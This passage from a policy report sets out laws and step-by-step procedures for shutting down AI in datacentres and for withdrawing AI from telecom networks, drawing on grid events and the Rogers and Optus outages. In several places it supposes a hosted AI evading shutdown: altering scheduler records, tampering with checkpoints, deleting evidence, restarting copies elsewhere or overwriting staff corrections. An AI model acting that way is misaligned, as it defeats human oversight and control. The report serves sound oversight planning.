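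Voluntary commitments could be quicker still. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. If those standards included a timed shutdown test, the largest American developers could run one within months. But the accord has no legal force, so a company that failed the test or stopped doing it would not break any law.

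### Speed and testing

The table compares the main legal instruments. "Standing capability" means that the instrument can make a company prepare before anybody orders a stop.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Standing capability? | Tests? | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Bill, general regime | Datacentres, cloud companies and other essential services | Yes, mainly for the operator's own systems | Probably, through regulations or the code | Not yet law |
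| UK Bill, national-security directions | Regulated companies, and others if ministers specify them | Against a particular threat | Possible as part of a direction | Not yet law |
| UK Bill, vendor-related directions | Companies that ministers specify | For a named supplier's product | Possible as part of a direction | Not yet law |
| Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 and 2022 regulations | Public network and service providers | Yes | Yes | Network security and removal of Huawei |
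| Communications Act 2003, section 132 | Public network and service providers | No | No | No known use against a major network |
| Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Part 2 | Almost anyone | For 30 days at a time | For 30 days at a time | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers and users of high-risk AI | Yes, a stop function | Before sale | Applies from December 2027 |
| NIS2 and the 2024 regulation | Datacentre and cloud companies; telecommunications operators under NIS2 only | Yes, as part of containment and continuity | Yes, for datacentre and cloud companies | General cyber-security |
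| US Communications Act, section 706 | Radio stations; wired networks in war | Yes, for broadcasters | Yes, for broadcasters | Cold War broadcasting plan |
| SOP 303 | Mobile operators, voluntarily | A procedure for shutting down service | Not public | No confirmed use |
| Texas SB 6 | New electricity users of 75 megawatts or more | Yes, for grid supply | No regular drills | Grid emergencies only |
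| Singapore's datacentre law | Large datacentres and cloud companies | Yes, by licence condition | Audits, and tests by condition | Passed in October 2026 |

The quickest way to order a shutdown is to use a power already in force, such as section 132 for a British network, but the order is of little use if the operator has never prepared for one. Procurement terms and the White House accord are probably the fastest ways to get companies to prepare, followed by licence conditions like Singapore's. All of these could produce requirements within months, but procurement terms and the accord apply only to companies that choose to take part.

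The UK's 2021 Act is the best of these instruments for requiring a tested capability in telecommunications. It is in force, covers failures as well as attacks, and lets Ofcom require tests. Ministers would need to add operational AI to the regulations, with a time limit and a fallback. The EU's 2024 regulation is the strongest existing basis for datacentres because it requires companies to practise containing an incident. The UK could match it through clause 29(1) and the code of practice, but probably not before 2028 if it gives datacentre operators as long to comply as it gave telecommunications operators.

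Colocation is the hardest case. Texas can cut the building's grid supply and Ofcom will be able to inspect its cooling, but neither power requires the tenant, who controls the servers, to prepare to shut down an individual model. A government could cover some tenants by regulating them as cloud companies, but it would need a new law for the rest. SB 1047's requirement that the operator be able to cut off an individual customer is a better starting point for that law than anything now in force.

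## Stopping AI in a datacentre step by step

Staff can usually stop a hosted AI model without cutting anyone's power, if someone with the right login acts in time. The full procedure starts with checking the order to shut down and ends with switching off whole halls, and staff should go only as far as they need to.

No operator appears to have published timings for a complete stop, so the times below are rough estimates. They assume that the site has prepared for a stop and has trained people on duty. Here, "landlord" means a colocation company, "cloud provider" means a company that rents out computing on its own servers, and "tenant" means a customer of either.

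| Step | Rough time | Who can do it | What keeps running | How staff confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the order | 5–15 minutes | Whoever receives it | Everything | Call back on a number agreed in advance |
| Take cooling and power out of AI control | 5–30 minutes, alongside the next steps | Landlord, or a cloud provider with its own building | All servers | Plant holds its fixed settings and ignores the AI's commands |
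| Find the machines | Minutes with a current inventory, days without | Tenant or cloud provider | Everything | Scheduler's list matches traffic and power readings |
| Suspend accounts and credentials | 1–10 minutes, but hours if old credentials stay valid | Tenant or cloud provider | Jobs that have already started | A test login fails |
| Stop new requests | 1–5 minutes | Tenant or cloud provider | Requests already accepted | A test request fails |
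| Drain or kill jobs | 30 seconds to 30 minutes | Tenant or cloud provider | Other customers' jobs, storage | No processes remain and server power falls to idle |
| Save state and logs | Minutes for a checkpoint, hours for large logs | Tenant or cloud provider | Stored copies of the model | Copies match the originals |
| Isolate the network | 5–15 minutes by command, up to an hour by hand | Each company, on its own equipment | Computing inside the isolated group | No traffic crosses the ports |
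| Cut power to racks | 10–30 minutes | Landlord or cloud provider; tenant in its own racks | Other racks, cooling | Meters on both supplies read zero |
| Cut power to halls | 15 minutes to over an hour | Landlord, or a cloud provider with its own building | Other halls and sites | Battery output reads zero and generators stay off |

### From the order to the right machines

A forged order would be an easy way to take a datacentre down, so the duty manager should end the call and ring back on a number that the company and the authority agreed beforehand. The American SOP 303 procedure includes a similar check on requests to shut down mobile networks. A second employee then writes down what the order covers. "Stop Company X's AI" could mean one account, one model or everything Company X runs, and establishing which may take longer than the call.

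To find the machines, staff have to combine three records: the landlord's record of which racks each tenant rents, the cloud provider's record of which servers each account is using, and the tenant's record of which jobs run the model. Schedulers move jobs around, so staff need a live query. The search also has to cover other sites because, as A-Team Insight points out, a model deployed in replicated containers (packaged copies of a program) may restart elsewhere. As with OpenAI's stray checkpoint, the first list will quite possibly be incomplete.

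### Cooling and power first

While some staff look for the model, others should disconnect operational AI from the building's controls. They switch the plant's controllers from remote to local, load fixed settings that provide ample cooling, and block the AI's login or unplug its connection. Then they watch the temperatures for several minutes. If the emergency involved only the cooling AI, they can stop here and leave every server running.

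This step matters even when the emergency is a hosted model. A shutdown may remove most of the building's heat within minutes, and the cooling controller's training data probably included no such drop. Software that manages batteries and generators is a bigger worry, because it could treat an opened breaker as a fault and restore the supply. The hosted model might also have broken into the building's systems.

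Facilities staff do this work, so it needn't delay anyone suspending an account, but they should finish before anyone cuts power. Pumps on liquid-cooled racks have to keep running until the chips stop, because chips under full load overheat very quickly without coolant.

### Stopping the model in software

Suspending an account blocks new logins but may leave existing ones working. Cloud services issue temporary credentials to programs. At Amazon Web Services, the credentials a program gets by taking on a role last an hour by default and can last up to 12 hours. Staff have to cancel these separately, typically with a rule that blocks every credential issued before a given time. An AI agent may also hold passwords for outside services, such as a code repository, and the cloud provider cannot revoke those.

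Next, staff disable the model's endpoint, the address where other software sends requests, and freeze the queue of waiting tasks. They must also turn off automatic restarts. Kubernetes, which many datacentres use to manage containers, keeps a set number of copies of a container running, so if someone stops one without lowering that number, Kubernetes starts a replacement.

Draining lets accepted work finish, while killing ends it at once. Draining disrupts customers less, but a model that is attacking a hospital shouldn't be left running for another half-hour. By default, Kubernetes signals a program to exit and kills it if it is still running 30 seconds later.

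The scheduler may then show no remaining jobs, but an AI with administrator access could have altered its records. Power meters on the racks give a more independent check. A server with eight AI chips can draw about 10 kilowatts when busy and much less when idle, so a rack drawing full power is still computing something.

When a job ends, the contents of the server's memory are lost, including an agent's current instructions and any keys it has stolen. Investigators may want this data, so staff must copy it, and save the final checkpoint of any training run, before killing the job. They can copy the logs afterwards, and should put them in storage that none of the suspended accounts can change. They should lock the model's weights, not delete them.

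If the AI is attacking outside computers, there is a good case for isolating the network before shutting anything down. Isolation protects the victims within minutes and keeps the memory intact. But the model continues to run on the isolated machines, where it could delete evidence.

### Landlord, cloud provider and tenant

A landlord typically supplies a locked cage, two power feeds, cooling, and cables to outside networks. Without a login to the tenant's servers, it cannot suspend a user, kill a job or save a checkpoint, and it cannot tell from outside the cage which server runs the dangerous model. It can open the tenant's circuit breakers and disconnect the tenant's cables in the room where the telecommunications lines enter. This shuts down much less equipment than closing the whole hall, as long as the landlord's drawings correctly show which breaker feeds which cage.

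A cloud provider has more options because it owns the servers and the software that divides them among customers. It can suspend an account or stop all of that account's machines. But it usually doesn't know what runs on them, and a customer that serves two models from one account would lose both. If the customer built the service, normally only the customer can stop one model and leave the other running, or suspend one of its own users.

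A chatbot company may rent servers from a cloud provider that leases a hall from a landlord. An order served only on the landlord would reach the company with the fewest ways to stop the AI. Leases could solve much of this problem by requiring each tenant to keep a contact on call who can carry out the software steps, and by letting the landlord cut that tenant off if the contact does not act within, say, 15 minutes.

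### What a stopped training run loses

Stopping a training run destroys less work than it might seem, because large runs fail often and developers plan for it. Frequent checkpoints waste time on saving, while rare ones lose more work at each failure. If a save takes *δ* minutes, failures come every *M* minutes on average, and the run saves every *τ* minutes, the share of time lost is roughly

*δ*/*τ* + *τ*/(2*M*).

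The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the work lost to failures, which on average fall halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when

*τ* = √(2*δM*).

In 1974, John Young published an approximation for the best interval between saves, √(2 × save time × average time between failures). With a save time of 2 minutes and a failure every 3 hours, the best interval is √(2 × 2 × 180), or about 27 minutes. An unplanned stop then loses about 13 minutes of work on average.

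The three-hour figure matches Meta's experience training Llama 3, released in 2024. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 chips. Kokolis and colleagues, also at Meta, later used failure records from the company's research clusters to project that a job on 16,384 chips would fail every 1.8 hours, and one on 131,072 chips about every 14 minutes.

At that larger size, two-minute saves would waste more than half the time, according to the formula. With a five-second save, the best interval is about a minute and a half, the lost time falls to 11%, and an unplanned stop loses about 46 seconds of work. Developers of the largest runs therefore have a strong reason to make saving fast, which also reduces the work lost in an emergency stop. ByteDance reported in 2025 that a three-month job on 9,600 chips did useful work 97% of the time.

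A 12-hour stop leaves 16,384 chips idle for about 197,000 chip-hours, while losing thirteen minutes of work on the same chips wastes only about 3,600. An operator that objects to an order should argue about the stop's length, which matters much more than its suddenness.

If there is time, staff can save a checkpoint just before stopping and lose almost nothing. The model keeps running for the two minutes this takes, so they should skip it if the model is doing serious harm. These figures assume that the last checkpoint is sound, which is less certain if the AI could have tampered with it.

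### Cutting connections and power

If the software steps fail, or staff don't trust them, the next option is to isolate the servers by shutting the ports on the network switches by command or pulling the cables by hand. Staff need to leave the out-of-band access connected, or they will lose control of the equipment. They should also make sure that the AI cannot use that access.

Cutting power to a rack usually takes two actions, because AI servers commonly draw from two separate supplies and keep running on either. Backup batteries can also keep servers running when power is cut at a switch inside the building or at the grid switch that Texas SB 6 requires. EC&M's *Safe Installation of IT Equipment* (2025), an article for electricians, warns that equipment on battery backup stays live after someone switches off the room's main panel.

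The backup system's layout determines which breakers matter. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability rules for the continent's power grid, describes the common designs. In a centralised design, each battery system serves a block of 2 to 5 megawatts, so staff can switch off a hall using a few breakers between the batteries and the racks. A decentralised design puts units of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks themselves, and staff may have to switch off hundreds of them. A third design uses a spinning flywheel to keep power flowing while a diesel engine starts. In all three, staff need to shut down the generators or prevent them from starting before they can consider the hall switched off.

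### The emergency power-off button

Some computer rooms have a single control that does much of this at once. The American rules for it are in Article 645 of the National Electrical Code, a model code that states and cities adopt. Section 645.10 requires a means of disconnecting all the electronic equipment in the room, and a similar means of disconnecting the room's dedicated heating, ventilation and air conditioning and closing the fire and smoke dampers. EC&M's *Protecting Information Technology Equipment and the NEC* explains that lighting can stay on. The controls must be within easy reach of authorised staff and emergency responders.

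Article 645 is optional. According to EC&M's *Exploring Requirements for Information Technology Equipment*, it allows less stringent wiring methods than the rest of the code if the designer accepts the disconnection rule. A designer who follows the ordinary wiring chapters can leave the button out. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *NEC 645 Might Not be for You* notes that IT managers dread these buttons as single points of failure. A legislator therefore can't assume that every datacentre has one. Local rules differ, though, and the California Code of Regulations' *Disconnecting Means* contains a similar requirement for information technology rooms, subject to an exception.

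The emergency power-off button exists to protect people from fire, flood and electrocution. UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* gives typical instructions for a university server room. Pressing the covered button at any exit cuts all power in the room, and people should do so only when there is a danger to safety.

The covers are there because people press the buttons by accident, often mistaking them for the door release. TechTarget's *emergency power off EPO button* recommends a clear lift-up cover, preferably with an alarm. In 2021 a New York subway control centre lost power, most likely because someone pressed an emergency power-off button that had no cover, according to investigators' findings quoted in NANOG's *Never push the Big Red Button (New York City subway failure)*, a thread on a network engineers' mailing list. Older figures suggest that this problem was once common. One supplier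 of backup power systems counted 20 such incidents between January 2002 and June 2003, or 13% of all failures of its systems, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Averting Disaster With the EPO Button*. Since 2011 the code has also let designers put the control outside the computer room, as IEEE's *Identifying and Eliminating Single Points of failure* (2017) notes.

The button is usually a poor choice in an AI emergency. It cuts off every customer in the room, destroys everything in memory and gives the servers no chance to shut down properly, but it does not affect copies of the model in the next room. It also stops the cooling, which any equipment still running on its own batteries would need.

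The one real advantage of a hard-wired button is that, like a circuit breaker, it can still work after an AI has taken over the management systems, as long as nobody has connected its circuit to the network. A better model for a shutdown duty may be a control in the American government's security catalogue, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff*. An organisation that adopts it must be able to cut power to any malfunctioning or threatened component without staff having to approach the equipment. Because the control allows a single component to be switched off, it is much closer to a graded stop. A stricter version adds protection against accidental or unauthorised use.

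### How fast a site may drop off the grid

Power stations have to match demand second by second. When a large datacentre switches off, the power stations briefly produce too much, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise. Grid companies have started to limit how quickly these sites may change their demand.

The *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026) from California ISO, which operates most of the state's grid, would limit changes in a large site's power demand to 20 megawatts a minute, averaged over ten minutes. It lists the same figure for Texas and for Southern Company, a utility group in the south-eastern United States. Alberta's limit is 10 megawatts a minute, while the American Transmission Company in the Midwest allows just under 30 for changes of more than 50 megawatts. At a steady 20 megawatts a minute, a 300-megawatt site would need 15 minutes to shut down and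 a 1,000-megawatt site would need 50.

The Californian limit would cover routine shutdowns but not automatic responses to faults. The proposal doesn't mention an emergency order to stop AI, so it is unclear whether an operator would have to obey the limit while complying with one. A drafter should settle this in advance, because an engineer with two conflicting legal duties may well choose the slower shutdown.

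The limit can also matter before anyone opens a breaker, because stopping a large training job makes thousands of chips go idle together, which can remove much of a site's demand within seconds. Staff can make the drop more gradual by stopping separate jobs in groups. A single job spread across the whole site is harder to stop gradually, but the operator can charge the site's batteries as the job ends or give the chips dummy calculations that taper off.

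### The Virginia load losses

On the evening of 10 July 2024, many datacentres in Virginia left the grid at once, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand. A lightning arrester had failed on a 230-kilovolt line, and the line's automatic equipment tried several times to restore it, which produced six faults in 82 seconds. The datacentres left the grid even though each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second and the protection system cleared them all correctly.

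NERC found that the datacentres' own controls, not the utility's equipment, had disconnected the load by moving the sites to backup power. Many of these controls counted voltage dips, and three within a minute would typically move a site to backup until someone reconnected it by hand. About 1,260 megawatts disconnected at the third dip and stayed off for hours. The grid's frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle, and operators had to disconnect equipment that was supporting the voltage. NERC judged that neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level, but warned that the risk would grow with the industry.

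A much larger loss followed on 22 July 2026, when another line fault in northern Virginia caused datacentres to switch about 3,800 megawatts of load to backup power. It was the largest event of its kind for PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. Voltage rose as the first sites disconnected, which caused others to disconnect too. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives preliminary findings that frequency reached 60.092 hertz, that PJM brought its power imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and that the datacentres returned to the grid within half an hour.

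The servers largely kept working. An Amazon Web Services engineer, writing in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, describes a building that switches to batteries and "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". The event is therefore good evidence that disconnecting a datacentre from the grid won't stop its AI.

It also gives some idea of how large a shutdown the grid can absorb. PJM was carrying about 100,000 megawatts that morning and lost nearly 4% of it without serious harm, so an emergency stop at one 300-megawatt site should be manageable there. Great Britain's system typically carries around 30,000 megawatts, so a loss as large as PJM's would be about an eighth of its load. If a minister ordered every large datacentre around London to shut down at once, the sudden loss of load could cause a second emergency.

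NERC's first response, *Large Load Interconnection, Study, Commissioning, and Operations* (2025), recommended that grid companies set separate limits on changes in demand for normal and emergency conditions, and agree how to contact large sites in a crisis. The companies' replies showed that they generally lacked adequate procedures. In May 2026, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) set out seven "essential actions", including collecting each site's maximum rate of change in demand and setting up direct communication with its staff. Companies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for doing nothing. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) said the work was urgent because these drops in demand happen within seconds and leave little or no time to react.

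Binding rules are close. In July 2026 the federal energy regulator, FERC, ordered NERC to file standards by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The standards passed NERC's final ballot in October, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026), and would apply to computing sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November. PJM expects the rules on staying connected through brief faults to follow in 2027.

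*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarises the August drafts, which would help with a shutdown duty. A site's owner would have to follow the grid operator's instructions. The site's operator would need a working voice link to the grid's control room, a way to detect when that link fails, and staff trained to take spoken orders. An AI shutdown could use the same people and much of the same procedure. But the drafts define only an owner and an operator of the site, so a landlord told to reduce demand would still have to either persuade its tenants to stop their jobs or cut their power at the breakers.

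An operator writing a stop procedure should agree with its grid company beforehand how fast it can shut down in an emergency, and list the grid control room's phone number beside the minister's. Staff should call the control room before stopping a job that fills the site, unless people are in immediate danger. They don't need to call before stopping one rack or one modest job.

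## Withdrawing AI from a telecommunications network

People still need to make calls when a network's AI goes wrong, so staff usually aim to remove the AI and keep the service running. After a successful withdrawal, every mast should be transmitting, including any the AI had put into sleep mode. Much of the work is finding everything the AI can change.

### Where the controls are

Operators have automated their radio settings since the 4G era. The first tools, self-organising network functions, each do one job, such as balancing load between cells or tuning handovers, which pass a moving phone from one cell to the next. They run in the base stations or in a central management system. The early ones follow fixed rules, so an operator may want to keep them as part of its fallback. Later ones learn their own policies, and Wadud, Sinha and colleagues point out in *Conflict Management in Autonomous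 Radio Access Networks* (2026) that engineers cannot list in advance how such functions will interfere with one another.

Newer networks may follow O-RAN, a design that lets operators mix equipment and software from different suppliers. It has two controllers. The slower one sets policy and hosts applications called rApps, which work over periods longer than a second. The faster one hosts xApps, which take between 10 milliseconds and a second to react. Researchers are also developing dApps, which run in the base station equipment. Staff cannot approve individual decisions at these speeds, so they have to control which applications may act. There could be many of these. Wadud and colleagues cite plans for "potentially hundreds of xApps" in dense areas and count more than 50 suppliers writing applications for the two controllers.

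Three connections matter for a withdrawal. According to *xTRUCE* (2026), a proposal for resolving conflicts between xApps, the slower controller sends policies to the faster one over a link called A1, the faster one sends commands to base stations over E2, and lasting configuration travels over O1. If an engineer blocks only E2, the AI can still reach the network by another route.

Traffic routing usually has its own central software, which calculates paths across the transport network and sends them to the routers. The software that puts idle cells to sleep may run as an rApp, belong to the management system, or be built into the base station by the manufacturer. Fault-handling agents log in to the management systems much as an engineer would, and can restart equipment or rewrite its configuration. They may have the widest access of any AI in the network, so staff should cancel their passwords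 and keys early.

At radio sites with AI chips, one server may both process radio signals and run a customer's model, so staff need a way to end the customer's job without taking the mast off the air. If the radio software uses a trained model to decode signals, staff also need conventional software ready to load in its place.

When staff shut down an AI application, other software may restart or replace it. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) describes AI agents that turn an operator's goals into policies for control applications. Staff should stop these agents before the applications, or the agents may give the job to another application. Staff also have to turn off automatic restarts, as they do in a datacentre. In a test described in *RIC-O* (2023), the management software moved a controller off a failed machine and restored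 its control loop in under 130 seconds.

### The procedure

No operator appears to publish how long it takes to withdraw its AI. The times in the table are rough estimates for a large network with a rehearsed procedure and a fallback already loaded.

| Step | Rough time | What may break | How it shows | Likely penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze automated changes | 1–10 minutes | Sleeping cells stay asleep; settings stop following the traffic | Slow data in neighbouring cells | Small at first, growing as people move |
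| Revoke the AI's right to change settings | 5–20 minutes | Base stations wait for advice from a missing controller | Handovers and new connections stall | Little, if staff cancel those requests first |
| Restore a known-good configuration | 30–90 minutes | Old settings don't match new sites | Dropped calls, alarms about missing neighbours | Short interruptions if cells restart |
| Move to fixed rules | Alongside the restoration | Busy cells overload; fewer cells sleep | Slower data, higher power use | Perhaps 10% of throughput; up to half as much energy again for some radios |
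| Staff the operations centre | Minutes for the shift on duty, two hours or more for others | Unpractised staff make mistakes | Unresolved alarms pile up | Staff time |
| Isolate a region, only if the rest fails | 15–60 minutes | All service there, including emergency calls | Traffic from the region disappears | All of the region's capacity |

The freeze should cover every automated change, including routine software updates, so that the network doesn't change while staff diagnose it. Staff should wake the sleeping cells at the same time. Otherwise, a cell that was asleep at 5 p.m. might stay asleep through the evening peak, because the software that would have woken it can no longer act. Staff could easily miss this, since a cell that sleeps on purpose may raise no alarm.

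Two features of the E2 link complicate the next step. *Managing O-RAN Networks* (2024), a guide to writing xApps, explains that an application can tell a base station to pause a procedure, such as a handover or a phone's first connection, and ask the controller what to do. If the controller is no longer connected, the phone may wait until a timer expires. An application can also leave a rule in the base station, which then follows it without asking again, so the AI's instructions could remain in force after staff disconnect the AI. While the link still works, staff should cancel the instructions to pause and ask, and delete the rules. They should then revoke the AI's credentials and block all three connections.

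Staff have to revoke the AI's write access before they restore any settings, because otherwise the AI will overwrite their corrections. Wadud and colleagues describe a similar conflict between two network functions. One lowers a handover setting to move users out of a crowded cell, while the other raises it to stop phones moving too early. Each function reverses the other's change in the next cycle, so the setting keeps changing.

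A configuration is only "known-good" for certain conditions. Settings saved at 3 a.m. may not cope with traffic at 7 p.m., and last month's copy won't include a mast that opened last week. The operator should keep a recent copy that has handled an evening peak. It should restore only the settings that the AI was allowed to change, because restoring everything could also undo a security fix. It should restore a few dozen cells first, check them, and then restore the rest in batches.

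Restoring old settings returns the network to its configuration at one point in time, and fixed rules then have to run it as traffic changes. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) mentions safeguards that restore a verified safe configuration or hand control to a cautious rule-based controller. In a live network, the rules might keep every cell on from 6 a.m. to midnight, use standard handover thresholds and give each link in the transport network a fixed weight.

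### What fixed rules cost in capacity and energy

Published results allow only a rough estimate of the lost capacity. AT&T said in 2012 that early trials of self-organising functions had improved data speeds and call retention by about 10% and cut overloading by about 15%. In a 2022 simulation by Lacava and colleagues, an AI application that steered phones between cells raised average throughput by about 50% compared with conventional rules. The AT&T trials are old, but they took place in a real network with competent engineers, so 10% is probably the better guess for an operator whose fallback rules are up to date. If capacity fell by 10%, a cell that had been running at 92% of its capacity would be loaded to 102% of what remained. Users of most cells would notice little, because most cells are much less busy than that.

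For routing, the quality of the fixed rules matters more than having AI. Using a planned AT&T backbone, Fortz and Thorup showed in 2000 that carefully chosen fixed weights came within a few per cent of the best possible routing. These weights carried at least roughly 50 per cent more traffic than the router maker's standard weights. An operator that falls back to the standard weights could therefore suffer serious congestion that a well-prepared fallback would avoid.

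Vodafone and Ericsson reported in 2025 that AI-driven sleep functions had cut the daily power use of 5G radios at selected London sites by up to 33%. Turning these functions off would therefore raise the radios' power use by up to 49% (1 ÷ 0.67). If 10,000 radios averaged 500 watts each without AI, losing the full 33% saving would use about 40 more megawatt-hours a day, costing about £10,000 at 25p a kilowatt-hour. That cost is too small to ever justify delaying a withdrawal. The extra power use matters more during a power cut, when masts run on batteries. A battery that would last four hours with the sleep functions might last only 2.7 hours without them, so the fallback needs its own battery-saving rules.

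### Staffing and isolation

Staffing comes fifth in the table, but the duty manager should start calling people in during the freeze because they may take hours to arrive. A few trained people who can adapt are more useful than a long manual. Kerry Schott, who led the independent review of an Australian outage in 2025, found that one of the operator's crisis manuals had more than 40 pages, too many for anyone to read in a crisis.

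Isolating a region means cutting its links to the rest of the network. This makes sense only if the fault is spreading and the AI still controls equipment there after staff have tried to revoke its access. Under Ofcom's resilience guidance, as summarised by Comms Council UK (2026), operators should consider "user-hours lost", which is the same kind of measure as the customer-hours used earlier to calculate the effect of false stops. User-hours are useful for comparing options, but they count an hour without video the same as an hour in which nobody can call an ambulance.

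### Rogers, July 2022

Two outages bear most closely on this procedure, although AI caused neither. The first began at 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022 at Rogers, a Canadian operator whose mobile and fixed-line networks shared one core. During the sixth phase of a seven-phase upgrade, staff deleted a filter from the routers that feed the core. The core routers received more routing information than they could process and, because nobody had set an overload limit, crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), the independent review for Canada's telecommunications regulator, the CRTC. Service returned gradually from that evening, and the outage ended at 7 a.m. the next day, after about 26 hours.

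Rogers' management network ran over the same core, so remote engineers lost access to the equipment they needed to repair. The operations centre had no backup link from another company. Staff reached it in person after 2 hours and 7 minutes, and others had to travel to the routers. Many couldn't phone one another because they were Rogers customers too. The company took nearly five hours to send SIM cards from other operators to its remote sites. Facebook's engineers had similar trouble in 2021.

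Rogers staff took about 14 hours to find the cause. They could not see the routers' error logs at first, and the company had made several changes that night, so it was hard to know which one to reverse. Once they found the cause, they let phones back onto the network gradually, because millions reconnecting at once could have overloaded it again.

Xona found the network's overall design sound and typical of a large operator, but criticised the missing overload limit, the management network and the process for approving changes. Rogers had first rated the upgrade as high risk, but an algorithm lowered the rating to low because the earlier phases had gone well. The change that caused the outage therefore skipped laboratory tests and senior approval. An operator could make the same mistake with an AI controller by treating thousands of harmless changes as proof that the next one is safe. Rogers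 later built a separate management network, and Xona judged its improvements satisfactory. The CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball (Rogers Communications Canada Inc.)* (2024) notes that Rogers confirmed carrying out all of the measures, including Xona's further recommendations.

The Rogers outage is strong evidence that withdrawing AI from a network requires out-of-band access and phones that work on another network, because staff who cannot reach a router cannot revoke an AI's permission to change it. Staff also need a complete log of the AI's changes, stored where the AI cannot edit it. Rogers struggled to pick out one bad change among several, and an AI could make thousands in an evening. But the outage is little evidence of how well a network runs on fixed rules, because the core failed completely and Rogers had no reduced service to fall back on.

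### Optus, September 2025

The Optus failure resembles a withdrawal more closely, because engineers took a component out of service and expected calls to go around it. Optus, Australia's second-largest operator, had asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade 18 firewalls, and the first 15 upgrades went well. The sixteenth firewall was at an exchange in South Australia, and firewalls like it did not normally need isolating. An Optus engineer had doubts about the procedure and chose to isolate it "to err on the side of caution". Nokia then selected a 2022 procedure that did not automatically divert traffic first, and three peer reviewers missed the omission.

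Nokia's engineers locked the gateway shortly after midnight on 18 September. Ordinary calls failed briefly and then connected by another route, but many calls to Triple Zero, the emergency number, did not. Optus commissioned Schott's review of the failure, and TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, reproduced an account of it from the trade newsletter CommsDay. According to that account, 455 of 605 attempts to reach Triple Zero failed. Of the 150 that connected, 84 went by another route within Optus and 66 through rival networks.

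Optus took almost 14 hours to restore emergency calls. Nokia dismissed the first alert as a side effect of the work, and a second alert led to a query but no investigation. Five customers told Optus they couldn't reach Triple Zero, but call-centre staff followed a script and didn't pass the reports on. Optus tested emergency calls only after the South Australian ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m. At 2:20 p.m., Optus told Nokia to unlock the gateway, and calls worked again within minutes.

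Early reports linked the outage to four deaths, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. By July 2026 Information Age (2026) put the number at two. That month the communications regulator took Optus to court, alleging 1,005 breaches of its emergency-call duties (ACMA (2026)). The maximum penalty is A$250,000 for each breach, or about A$251 million in total. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

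Schott counted at least ten mistakes and blamed a lack of care and of "disciplined adherence to procedure". Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on a blog about system failures, disputes this, arguing that the engineers carried out the procedure that Nokia had selected and reviewers had approved, and that Schott's review never explains why Nokia selected it. This criticism seems right about the final step, though other staff did miss meetings and ignore alerts. It also matters for a withdrawal, because staff who carefully follow a written procedure will still cut off calls if it leaves out the step that moves traffic.

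The Optus outage shows that isolating equipment can do more harm than leaving it alone, so staff withdrawing AI should divert traffic and confirm that it is flowing before they disconnect anything. It also shows that emergency calls can fail while ordinary calls still work. Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the failure in a few states. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that Telstra, which runs the Triple Zero call platform, saw nothing unusual either, because 66 extra calls over 14 hours were too few to notice. Staff should therefore make test calls in every affected region after each step of a withdrawal, under an arrangement already agreed with the emergency service.

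### Emergency calls and half-working masts

A phone that cannot use its own network is supposed to place an emergency call through any other network in range. This works best when the home network's signal has disappeared. At Rogers, the masts kept transmitting after the core failed, so many phones stayed attached to a network that could not connect them to 9-1-1. Similarly, in an earlier Optus outage, in November 2023, 3G masts kept transmitting without a working network behind them. About 2,700 emergency calls failed that day, according to Davis (2024), in *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability*.

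If withdrawing AI leaves a mast unable to carry emergency calls, the operator should usually switch off the mast's signal so that phones search for another network. But if no other network covers the area, switching off the signal gains nothing, and staff should concentrate on repair.

Even when emergency calls successfully move to another network, Schott found that many may take 40 to 60 seconds to do so. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* reports concern that callers who hear only silence will hang up. An obscure timer setting may have made the delay worse. To fix a problem with one phone model, Optus had cut the time a phone keeps trying an emergency call to 10 seconds, while other Australian networks used 150 to 600 seconds. Optus has since gone back to 600. An operator would be wise to deny its AI permission to change such timers, and to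 check them when restoring old settings.

Emergency calling may also recover later than other services. In July 2026 a neglected timing system brought down much of Telstra's network, and more than 600 emergency calls failed. Most services were back by 4 p.m. on the Wednesday of the outage, but The Daily Aus' *Telstra faces Senate inquiry after major outage last week* reports that problems with Triple Zero lasted until 1:30 p.m. on Thursday. Investigators found that Telstra lacked the expertise to maintain the timing system properly, according to SBS News' *Revealed* (2026).

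### Hospitals, the power grid and other networks

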